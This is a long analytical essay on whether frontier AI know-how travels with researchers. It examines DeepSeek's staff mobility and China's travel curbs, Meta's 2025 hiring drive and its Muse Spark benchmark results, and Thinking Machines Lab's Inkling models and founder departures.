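The Carnegie figure is better evidence of how many researchers stay in America than the Hoover Institution's seemingly conflicting finding that 70.3% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China. Carnegie starts with a group in America and follows them, whereas Zegart and Johnston's Hoover study selected people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers, so most of them were bound to be in China. A similar study of OpenAI would find that most of its internationally mobile Chinese researchers had ended up in America. If anything, 70.3% is surprisingly low for people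 who had recently worked for a company based in Hangzhou, which is another reason to suspect mistaken identities.

Wider counts show that the United States and China both rely on researchers trained in China. The research group MacroPolo found that 47% of researchers with papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had taken their first degree in China. Of the same group, 42% worked in the United States and 28% worked in China, up from 11% three years earlier.

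American labs employ many graduates of the same universities DeepSeek recruits from. If the two groups are about equally able when they graduate, differences between labs must come from on-the-job learning and equipment. Many engineers in Beijing and San Francisco also know each other from university and can discuss their work.

People also move between companies within China. Researchers told Lambert that changing labs is normal, and in Beijing a competitor may be a short walk away. Luo Fuli, one of the 31 researchers named as authors on all of DeepSeek's papers, now leads Xiaomi's language model work. Know-how that DeepSeek acquired without foreign help can therefore reach other Chinese developers through personal contact.

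### Whether DeepSeek got the know-how some other way

DeepSeek could have acquired frontier know-how, or something about as useful, without its staff meeting anyone from OpenAI, possibly through distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, whereas about 4 billion were enough to distil R1 into smaller models. In September 2026, China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

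Distillation is a poor explanation of R1, though it may explain a good deal about more recent models. OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek had no easy way to train on the full text, and R1-Zero learned to reason through RL alone. OpenAI probably helped most by showing that long reasoning worked.

Published papers are a better explanation, because DeepSeek could read about the transformer, scaling laws and reinforcement learning, and other Chinese companies could later read DeepSeek's reports. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Lambert says that many Chinese companies roughly matched the best open-weight models in only six months. Some of them had started building such models only after DeepSeek did.

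This suggests that a good public report, together with released weights, can replace a lot of contact between researchers. But these companies could also hire from DeepSeek or Alibaba, so they weren't relying on papers alone. They caught up with other open-weight developers, not with OpenAI or Anthropic. The remaining gap could be due to what frontier labs don't publish, or to chips.

Nobody can rule out that a few returnees, or one well-placed friend, were enough to give DeepSeek the know-how it needed. But this explanation only works if frontier know-how is mostly secrets that a few people can pass on, rather than knowledge that a team holds collectively.

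The claim that DeepSeek did not fall far behind is also open to question. DeepSeek took about four months to match o1 and, by its own estimate, was still three to six months behind with V4. These lags are roughly what one would expect if contact with a frontier lab saved a developer four months.

DeepSeek's success is strong evidence that a lab can build a model close to the frontier without the contact that Collins's laser builders needed to succeed. It is much weaker evidence about whether contact speeds up the work. DeepSeek's engineers most likely learned what they could from papers and acquired the rest through practice, which took time and chips.

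### Limits on travel

Chinese officials seem to think people take valuable know-how with them when they leave. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. Some engineers previously had to report only their travel plans. Bloomberg's story, which ThePrint ran as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), says officials choose people for their importance to the country rather than just their seniority or employer.

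The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that top researchers have had to hand their passports to their employers, and that the controls began at DeepSeek earlier in the year. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) links the policy to Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore. In April, Chinese officials told Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus and stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving China.

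The limits have since broadened. Investment rules that took effect on 1 July restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. In late September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, notes that this is not a blanket ban and may not apply to every restricted person's family. Under separate rules in force since 15 September, officials can stop citizens from leaving if their violations of export-control or technology-transfer rules could endanger China's industrial or technological security.

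These controls are only weak evidence that Chinese labs have know-how worth protecting, because a government loses little by restricting travel, whether or not the people affected know anything that OpenAI doesn't.

The controls may keep more know-how out of China than they keep in. A researcher at an American lab who is thinking of returning to China now has to consider that it might be hard to leave again. Young engineers may also choose to go abroad before they become important enough to restrict. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" for retaining talent.

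If personal contact saves Chinese developers months, they should fall further behind as fewer of their researchers travel and fewer emigrants return. A lag that stayed the same through 2027 would suggest that contact matters little. A longer lag would be harder to interpret, because the shortage of Nvidia chips could also cause it.

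## Meta's 2025 hiring drive and the Muse Spark models

DeepSeek seems to have built R1 without hiring a team from the frontier labs. Meta tried the opposite a few months later, offering very large sums to people who had worked at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta already had plenty of chips, so if know-how moves with people, the new hires should have made a large difference.

Meta had fallen well behind by then. Its Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model in the summer of 2024, but Llama 4, released in April 2025, was widely seen as a failure. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta later admitted it had raised Llama 4's published benchmark scores by using specialised versions that it never released.

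### The recruits

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer and took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang and Mark Zuckerberg then offered researchers at rival labs pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including stock. One offer, to Andrew Tulloch of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, could have been worth $1.5 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by To Vima. Tulloch turned it down but joined Meta that October.

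By mid-August Meta had hired more than 50 people for the effort. More than 20 came from OpenAI, at least 13 from Google, three each from Apple and xAI, and two from Anthropic. Zuckerberg described some of the first recruits in a memo that Fortune (2025) published:

| Recruit | Previous lab | Work there |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | RL on chains of thought, the o-series of reasoning models |
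| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | GPT-4o's voice mode, o4-mini, multimodal post-training |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI, earlier Google | Image generation |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini, GPT-4.5, reasoning for the Operator agent |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Inference (running trained models efficiently) |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Pretraining for Gemini, reasoning for Gemini 2.5, Chinchilla |

These six people had worked on nearly every stage of building a reasoning model. Bansal, Bi and Lin had all worked on OpenAI's o-series, so Meta was hiring part of a team as well as individuals. Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported that Bi and three other OpenAI researchers signed on the same day. One of those three, Shengjia Zhao, had helped build the original ChatGPT and became the new unit's chief scientist in July (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*).

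The contracts suggest that Meta wanted more than secrets. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, the stock typically depended on performance and could take more than the usual four years to vest, so people who left early might forfeit some of it. Recruits could have told Meta their old labs' secrets in the first week. Paying them to stay for years makes more sense if Meta also wanted their judgement, although it would also have wanted to keep them away from rivals.

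The size of the offers is weaker evidence. Meta has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing infrastructure, and a researcher who made $100 billion worth of computing 1% more productive would be worth about $1 billion. The offers could therefore have made sense even if Meta expected each recruit to improve efficiency only slightly.

### The claim of a tenfold saving

Muse Spark, the new unit's first model, came out on 8 April 2026. Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining system, changing the architecture, optimisation and data selection. The company said it could now match the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute.

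This claim covers only pretraining and rests on an extrapolation. Meta trained a series of small models with the new recipe and fitted a scaling law, a curve that predicts performance from compute. It then compared how much compute each recipe needed to reach the same performance.

A small error in the curve can change the estimated compute saving a lot. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.15, and the curve is extrapolated to 1,000 times the compute of the largest small model. If the true exponent is −0.14, reaching the target loss takes 1.6 times as much compute as predicted, and a tenfold saving becomes about sixfold. Meta hasn't said how far it extrapolated. Outsiders also can't check the result against the finished model because, as *Life After Llama* notes, Meta didn't disclose Muse Spark's size, architecture or training data.

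Even if the saving is real, it may not be unusual. Llama 4 Maverick was a year old, and Epoch AI's best guess is that the field becomes about ten times as efficient each year. By that estimate, Meta only had to improve as fast as the field to achieve the saving. If efficiency instead triples each year, according to RAND's figures, Meta's gain was at least three times that of a typical developer.

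Maverick was also a weak baseline. A developer that starts behind can gain a lot by adopting what others have published, and Meta's staff could read detailed reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Moonshot's claimed gain from K2 to K3, also over a year, was only about 2.5-fold, but it started from a much better model. So Meta's tenfold gain could have come largely from methods that anyone could have copied.

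Meta also said that Muse Spark was significantly more efficient than "the leading base models available for comparison", which would be better evidence of imported know-how if true. The closed labs don't release their base models, so these were presumably open-weight ones. If Meta did overtake DeepSeek and Moonshot in pretraining efficiency, it must have known something that their reports left out. But the claim rests on the same extrapolation, and Meta has a history of presenting its own results too favorably.

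The company also reported that RL, which it called notoriously unstable at large scale, now gave "smooth, predictable gains". It measured how often the model solved a problem in one attempt and how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. Training can raise the first rate just by making the model settle on one approach, but then the second rate stalls. In Meta's run, both rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Accuracy also improved on problems the model had not seen in training.

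Meta would have hoped to get stable RL from hires like Bansal and Lin, but it also had its own expertise. The largely Meta-based ScaleRL study came out six months before Muse Spark. Either the new hires or Meta's existing researchers could have been responsible for Muse Spark's stable RL.

### Scores since April 2026

Muse Spark scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at release, compared with 18 for Maverick, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher.

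The jump from Maverick's 18 to Muse Spark's 52 overstates what the recruits contributed, because Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, while Maverick answers immediately. DeepSeek had published a method for training reasoning models 15 months earlier, so Meta could probably have made much of this gain without hiring anyone from OpenAI.

In June the benchmarking firm moved to a harder version of its index, as Artificial Analysis (2026) describes, and Muse Spark's score fell to 43. All the scores in this table come from that version:

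| Month | Meta's model | Score | Leading closed model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark 1.0 | 43 | GPT-5.4 | 51 | 8 |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 9 |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 7 |

The July scores are from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) and the August scores are from its *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). The gap in April may have been larger than eight points, since GPT-5.4 was only one of three models ahead of Muse Spark. Meta improved quickly over these four months, by 11 points, but the leaders also improved quickly, and most of Meta's catching up happened before April.

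Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 57 in August, three points above Muse Spark 1.2. Much of that difference may have come from the grading. One day later, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI model it used to check some answers. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7, more than any other model (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The two models may therefore have been about equally good. Even that would count against the theory that Meta had bought a large advantage, because Moonshot had far less money and no comparable group of recruits from frontier labs.

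Muse Spark 1.3 followed in September. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reports that it scored 61 on the revised index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. A version in limited preview scored 62. GPT-5.6 Sol had been out since at least early July, so by this measure Meta was about two months behind OpenAI. It was also only a point ahead of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3.

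On 12 October Meta released a larger model, Muse Wonder, and a stronger version called Muse Wonder Full. Wang told Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, that these were "true frontier models". In independent testing, Muse Wonder scored 44 on the next version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). On that version Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. Once Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, Meta's model was again behind an open-weight one. Muse Wonder Full may well score higher than 44, and it had the best score of any model on one of the nine tests, which involves reasoning about professional documents.

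Meta appears much further behind the leader in November than in September, but the index changed between those months. Private test sets and tests with hidden answers make up 60% of the new version's weight. The switch alone widened the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model from three points to 12. It may have widened Meta's gap too, which would mean that its models' earlier closeness to the frontier was partly specific to the older tests. Artificial Analysis' *Meta* lists Muse Spark 1.3 at 37 on the new version, about the same score as Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 5.5.

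### Recruits, chips or data

Llama 4 is the best argument that the recruits mattered. Meta was one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips in 2025 and still produced a poor model. A year later it had a good one, Muse Spark, which it described as "small and fast by design". A shortage of compute therefore didn't hold Llama 4 back, and Muse Spark's quality probably didn't come from a huge training run.

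Muse Spark also completed the index in April with only 58 million output tokens, while GPT-5.4 used 120 million and Claude Opus 4.6 used 157 million. A developer can't get this efficiency just by adding chips. Meta achieved it partly by penalising long thinking during RL. On some tests the model first improved by thinking for longer, then compressed its reasoning under the penalty, and then lengthened it again and improved further.

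Meta has kept this strength. In November, its small model Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.14 per task, compared with $0.41 for Haiku. Prices are weaker evidence than token counts, though, because a rich company can sell below cost. Zuckerberg had promised "aggressive pricing" in July, according to *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026).

Meta spent nine months replacing its existing system, which fits the idea that the recruits had to rebuild embodied knowledge. If they had brought only secrets, Meta could have applied them to the existing system within weeks. But Meta may have needed a new system anyway, and any large model takes months to train and test.

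For Muse Wonder, compute is a more likely explanation. Meta trained it at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks that the final stages of training had targeted and tasks that they hadn't. For a given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the others than the trend for Muse Spark predicted. Meta attributes this to a larger and stronger base model. A larger base model takes more compute to train, so by Meta's account some of the improvement came from scale.

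Purchased data probably helped too. Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians to prepare training data on health, and by Meta's own figures Muse Spark beat every rival on HealthBench Hard, a medical benchmark. The model was weaker at coding and long agent tasks, where Meta's recruits from OpenAI should have been most useful.

Meta later put many of its own engineers to work on data. In March 2026 it set up an applied AI unit to build what an internal memo called "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". The unit started too late to do much for the first Muse Spark, but agent tasks then improved faster than any other area. On a benchmark of realistic office work, Meta's rating rose from 1,371 for version 1.1 to 1,631 for version 1.2, released a month later. The timing makes a large effort to build training tasks a likelier explanation than know-how that arrived with the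 hires of summer 2025, but this is only a guess, because Meta hasn't published what the unit produced.

Other companies also caught up at about the same time. Within eight days in July, Meta, Moonshot and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, all released strong models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5. If several followers gained on the leaders together, their progress probably had some common causes, such as public research, distillation or better coding tools. Hiring may have allowed Meta to recover from a worse starting position, but it wasn't necessary for getting close to the frontier.

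### Departures and internal conflict

Some of the recruits soon left. By late August 2025, the question was whether Zuckerberg could keep them, Field (2025) wrote in *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. Wired reported that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight had returned to OpenAI after less than a month. They had enough time to share a secret but far too little to train colleagues in a skill. Rishabh Agarwal, one of the researchers behind ScaleRL, also left. Meta's RL still worked, so either he had already taught his colleagues what they needed or they could do without him.

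Meta had also been losing the team that made its earlier models. Business Insider found in May 2025 that only three of the first Llama paper's 14 authors still worked there. Several of the others had left long before Llama 3.1 came out, and that model was a success, so the departures may not explain Llama 4's problems.

The hiring drive then unsettled the people who remained. Weiss writes that staff felt "whiplashed" as Wang and Zuckerberg rebuilt the organisation, and that some engineers in the applied AI unit found their data collection work mind-numbing. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division but spared the small group with most of the new recruits. The applied AI unit reports to Meta's chief technology officer rather than to Wang, and many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging against the failure of Wang's group.

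Conflict like this matters if frontier know-how is largely collective. At Meta, an RL specialist from OpenAI had to work with strangers, some of whom resented the newcomers' pay or feared for their own jobs. Twenty people from OpenAI could bring their own skills and some shared habits, but not the rest of the company. This would explain why Meta needed nine months to produce a good model and was still behind OpenAI after more than a year. It isn't the only explanation, since OpenAI kept improving during that time.

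If a few of the people who left OpenAI for Meta had held tacit knowledge that OpenAI couldn't replace, it should have suffered, but it doesn't seem to have. In late October 2026 its GPT-6 Astra scored 57, one point behind Anthropic's best model and seven ahead of Google's. Anthropic, in the lead, had lost only two people to Meta by mid-August 2025, and Google, furthest behind, had lost at least 13, but these are small numbers for companies with thousands of staff. OpenAI also kept its code, its records of past experiments and most of the people who had worked with those who left.

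## Thinking Machines Lab and the movement of researchers between labs

Meta's recruits joined a company that already had thousands of engineers and plenty of chips, so it is hard to tell what they contributed. Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, is a simpler case. It trained its models from scratch and released the weights. If experience from frontier labs is the main thing open-weight developers lack, Thinking Machines should be well ahead of the others.

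### The founders and their resources

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024 and launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Her five co-founders, John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Luke Metz and Andrew Tulloch, had all worked at OpenAI. Schulman had helped found OpenAI and led the work on the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, then spent a few months at Anthropic. Zoph had run post-training at OpenAI. Weng joined OpenAI in about 2018 and rose to vice-president of research and safety, according to Huxiu's *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026).

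Kahn and Goldman (2026) report in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion. It was the largest seed round in Silicon Valley at the time. In April 2026 the company made a deal with Google for cloud access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain*.

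Thinking Machines Lab released its first production model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion on each token. The lab's *Inkling* (2026) reports that the model was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video.

By the usual formula, 6 × N × D, Inkling's pretraining took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is far more than Kimi K2 took and about the same as DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out three months earlier. Comparing Inkling with V4-Pro is therefore a rough test of the know-how hypothesis, since the two models used similar compute but only Inkling's team had frontier veterans.

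### Inkling's scores

Inkling scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index in July, three points above Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the previous best American open-weight model (Artificial Analysis, *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model*, 2026). On the same version of the index, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and Meta's first Muse Spark, from April, scored 43. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in the same month as Inkling, scored 57.

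The model card on Hugging Face has more detailed comparisons, which Thinking Machines compiled itself:

| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard academic questions (HLE, text only) | 29.7 | 29.4 | 35.9 | 35.9 | 47.2 | 53.3 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Pro) | 54.3 | 50.7 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 64.6 | 80.0 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 63.8 | 51.3 | 71.3 | 64.0 | 89.5 | 84.6 |
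| Office work (GDPval-AA, a rating) | 1,233 | 1,009 | 1,190 | 1,307 | 1,748 | 1,760 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 79.8 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 76.5 | 72.7 | 63.5 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro beats Inkling on four of the five tests, two of them narrowly. So a team led by OpenAI veterans did slightly worse than DeepSeek with about the same pretraining compute, while the hypothesis predicts it would do clearly better.

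The comparison is imperfect. Inkling was the company's first large model, whereas DeepSeek had been releasing them for years. Some of Inkling's compute went into learning from images, audio and video. The two developers may have spent very different amounts on RL, and both may have learned from other companies' models. Small differences in scores mean little because, as Raschka points out, several of the scores come from outside reports with different test set-ups. But a large advantage from frontier experience should still have been visible.

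### What the veterans borrowed

Thinking Machines took much of Inkling's recipe from other open-weight developers, although its founders might have been expected to teach them. weijinresearch's *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* traces the model's mixture-of-experts design to DeepSeek-V3. Thinking Machines trained most of the weights with Muon, as Moonshot and DeepSeek had. It started post-training by having Inkling imitate answers from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5.

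This imitation took little compute. Most of the post-training compute went into RL, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks, and training stayed stable through two long runs. Having Schulman as a founder may have helped, but the ScaleRL recipe had been public for nine months by then and could also explain the stability.

Thinking Machines may have borrowed DeepSeek's design even if its founders knew of a better one. The design comes with free software for running it efficiently, and a published method carries less legal risk than one remembered from a former employer. Thinking Machines also made some unusual choices of its own, such as giving every layer short convolutions, which mix information between neighbouring tokens. Raschka notes that the company published no ablations of these convolutions, so outsiders can't tell how much they helped.

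Inkling used relatively few tokens, averaging 25,000 output tokens per task on the index, compared with 37,000 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 38,000 for Kimi K2.6. Muse Spark also used few tokens, and Meta had also hired from OpenAI, so people may have brought this skill with them. If so, Thinking Machines soon stopped relying on it. Its next main model used about 150,000 tokens per task.

That model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 31 in November on the newer, harder version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). The first Inkling-Small, released 14 weeks earlier, scores 13 on that version. Some of the gain comes from the extra tokens and a larger model. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab also credits more efficient pretraining and one large RL run that included hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. For many of these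 tasks, an AI grader judged the model's approach as well as whether its code passed the tests.

Most of the founders had left by the time Inkling 2 Small came out. They may have designed systems that the company still uses, but such fast improvement on a model only a few months old seems to come more from practice than from knowledge of how OpenAI did things in 2024.

Inkling 2 Small still scores well below the leaders, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. Thinking Machines does better among small models. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives Inkling 2 Mini a score of 20, the same as Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, although Inkling 2 Mini uses about a fifth as many parameters per token.

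Mistral is a similar company in Paris, whose founders came from DeepMind and Meta in 2023. Thinking Machines tested several models on 69 problems that involve making code run faster on GPUs. On average, Mistral Large 4 solved 50, Thinking Machines' own Inkling 2 Small 54, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 55, Kimi K3.1 Pro 60.5 and GPT-6 Astra 63. The models from the two companies founded by frontier-lab veterans scored below both Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek and Kimi, though this is only one test and Thinking Machines ran it.

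### Departures to OpenAI and Meta

Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025. On 14 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it had hired Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). Two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, left within a day or so. Four of the five who left in January went to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*.

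Murati had dismissed Zoph before OpenAI's announcement. Press reports give conflicting reasons, and Simo told OpenAI's staff that the company did not share the reported concerns.

A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. Kahn and Goldman also suggest that a small lab may struggle to get enough chips for the research its staff want to do, and that the lack of a clear product had frustrated some staff. The timing probably mattered too, because employees at start-ups usually receive their first shares after a year.

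Weng announced in late July that she was leaving because her health could no longer sustain a co-founder's workload. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed her return the day after she stepped down. She now works there on using AI to build better AI. Only two of the six founders, Murati and Schulman, remain at Thinking Machines.

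Counts of the departures vary. In April 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta had hired five founding members, while Business Insider reported seven. The most useful count comes from Business Insider, which checked LinkedIn profiles, spoke to four sources and found that 13 of the 42 founding members had left by that spring. Huxiu still gave the number as 13 in July, although Weng's departure must have raised it to at least 14.

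Business Insider's two counts imply that at least ten of the 13 went to Meta or OpenAI, since seven joined Meta and Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz joined OpenAI. Both companies keep their best models closed.

Thinking Machines has also hired many people, and its staff grew to more than 150. *Meta's loss is Thinking Machines' gain* finds that the company has recruited more researchers from Meta than from any other employer. They include its new chief technology officer, Soumith Chintala, who spent 11 years at Meta and co-created PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use to build models. These recruits bring a lot of engineering skill, but Meta was behind the frontier while most of them worked there, so they brought less frontier know-how than the people who left for OpenAI took away.

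### Where researchers go

In the summer of 2026, Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, has also joined Anthropic. In 2025, CNBC reported that Microsoft had hired about two dozen people from Google DeepMind within months, according to TrendForce.

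Famous names are a poor guide to how most researchers move. The venture capital firm SignalFire, which follows careers through public profiles, published broader figures in May 2025:

| Company | Staff retained after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

If Thinking Machines kept losing founding members at its early rate, it would have about 55% of them left after two years. That is a lower share than at any of the four, although the founding group was small, at 42 people, and rivals had specifically targeted its members.

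SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to one in Anthropic's favor. The labs' sizes could explain part of this. If one lab has six times as many staff as another and everyone is equally likely to switch, six people will move to the smaller lab for each one who moves back. Anthropic was also growing quickly and had many new employees with a financial reason to stay. The figures predate Meta's hiring drive, so they don't show where people went in 2026.

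Still, the large flows of researchers in these data are between companies that keep their best models closed. A researcher who moves from DeepMind to Anthropic may narrow the gap between those two labs, but a developer of open-weight models gains nothing unless Anthropic publishes or accidentally reveals something.

This could noticeably lengthen the lag. If hiring brings a new method to rival closed labs three months before open-weight developers get it, open-weight developers would fall a further 1.2 to 1.8 months behind those rivals, by the same rough calculation used earlier for publication delays. This is an upper estimate because it assumes equal compute and that every improvement starts at a closed lab.

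The leading closed labs remain closely matched. Google was eight points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index in late October 2026, then took first place on 28 October with Gemini 4 Carbon. This counts against the idea that people drive progress at the frontier, because Google had just lost Shazeer and many others. They may have done most of their work on Gemini 4 before leaving, in which case the damage would show up later. OpenAI's faster progress in pretraining began in February, months before Shazeer arrived.

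### Routes to open-weight developers

Some know-how leaves the closed labs with their staff. The founding of Thinking Machines is an example, as are the few researchers who returned from American labs to China. But Thinking Machines also shows how easily a richer lab can reverse such a move. An open-weight developer in San Francisco that hires people from OpenAI can lose them to OpenAI again. Kahn and Goldman point out that DeepSeek and Moonshot don't compete for the same pool of talent, which may protect them.

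Veterans can spread know-how further by publishing it. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* describes research the company has shared, including a way to keep a model's outputs consistent regardless of how many requests a server handles at once. This is directly relevant to the mismatch in RL between the program that generates outputs and the one that trains the model. The company has also published research about on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model scores the answers a weaker one generates.

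Customers of Thinking Machines Lab's product, Tinker, pay to use some of the lab's engineering knowledge without having to learn it. They decide how to fine-tune an open-weight model, and Tinker handles the distributed training. Using Tinker doesn't teach them much about pretraining data, though, and Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found almost nothing of interest in the company's documentation of its training data.

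Informal talk is harder to measure. The innovation scholar Eric von Hippel found in 1987 that engineers at American steel mills routinely traded process know-how with engineers at rival firms. They helped people who could return the favour, and these trades made most sense when the information was useful but not vital to either firm. If AI researchers behave the same way, they should share many small fixes but few of their lab's most valuable secrets. They should also share more with people at other closed labs, because a developer that has already published its methods has little left to trade.

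Epoch AI's rumour about Anthropic's early reasoning model shows that news about a frontier lab can reach outsiders. But when visitors to one Chinese lab told their hosts how many chips OpenAI has per researcher, the hosts' reaction suggests that even simple facts don't always spread far.

### How much one person can carry

A study of Wall Street analysts offers some evidence on how well skill transfers between employers. Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda (2008) found that when star analysts switched firms, their performance dropped immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. The drop was largest for those who moved alone or to a firm with weaker capabilities, while those who moved to a stronger firm had no significant drop.

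Training models is a different job, but it probably depends even more on colleagues and equipment. If the same pattern holds, a researcher who leaves OpenAI for a start-up should become less effective, then recover on returning. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz also went back as a group, with Metz and Schoenholz reporting to Zoph. OpenAI may therefore have gained more from their return than it lost when they first left.

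A researcher who leaves can remember a clipping value, a list of ideas that failed and roughly what a good data mixture looks like. The code, the saved checkpoints and the colleagues who know the other parts of the system stay behind. Jumper is best known for his work on protein structures, so he may know little about Gemini's training that Anthropic could use. Shazeer helped lead Gemini and presumably knows much more about how it was trained.

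Secrets also go out of date. Suppose a recruit brings all the know-how of a lab that is nine months ahead of the new employer. The employer would have reached the same point by itself in nine months. If efficiency grows g-fold a year and the employer first uses the knowledge t months after the recruit left the old lab, the employer's efficiency rises by a factor of g^((9 − t)/12).

| Months before first use | Gain if efficiency grows 3× a year | Gain if efficiency grows 10× a year |
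|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3× | 5.6× |
| 3 | 1.7× | 3.2× |
| 6 | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| 9 | none | none |

No single recruit knows everything, so the real gains must be smaller. Delays also reduce them a lot. Meta took nine months to release a model after its hiring drive, though it could apply some of its recruits' knowledge sooner.

Most of Thinking Machines' founders left OpenAI between August and November 2024, at least 20 months before Inkling came out. The secrets they knew from OpenAI had probably lost most of their value by then. OpenAI had only just released its first reasoning model when they left, and other developers had since published several recipes for training one. Inkling is therefore a fair test of the value of veterans' judgement. Someone who left OpenAI this autumn and immediately joined an open-weight developer would be a better test of the value of fresh secrets, which Inkling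 tests poorly.

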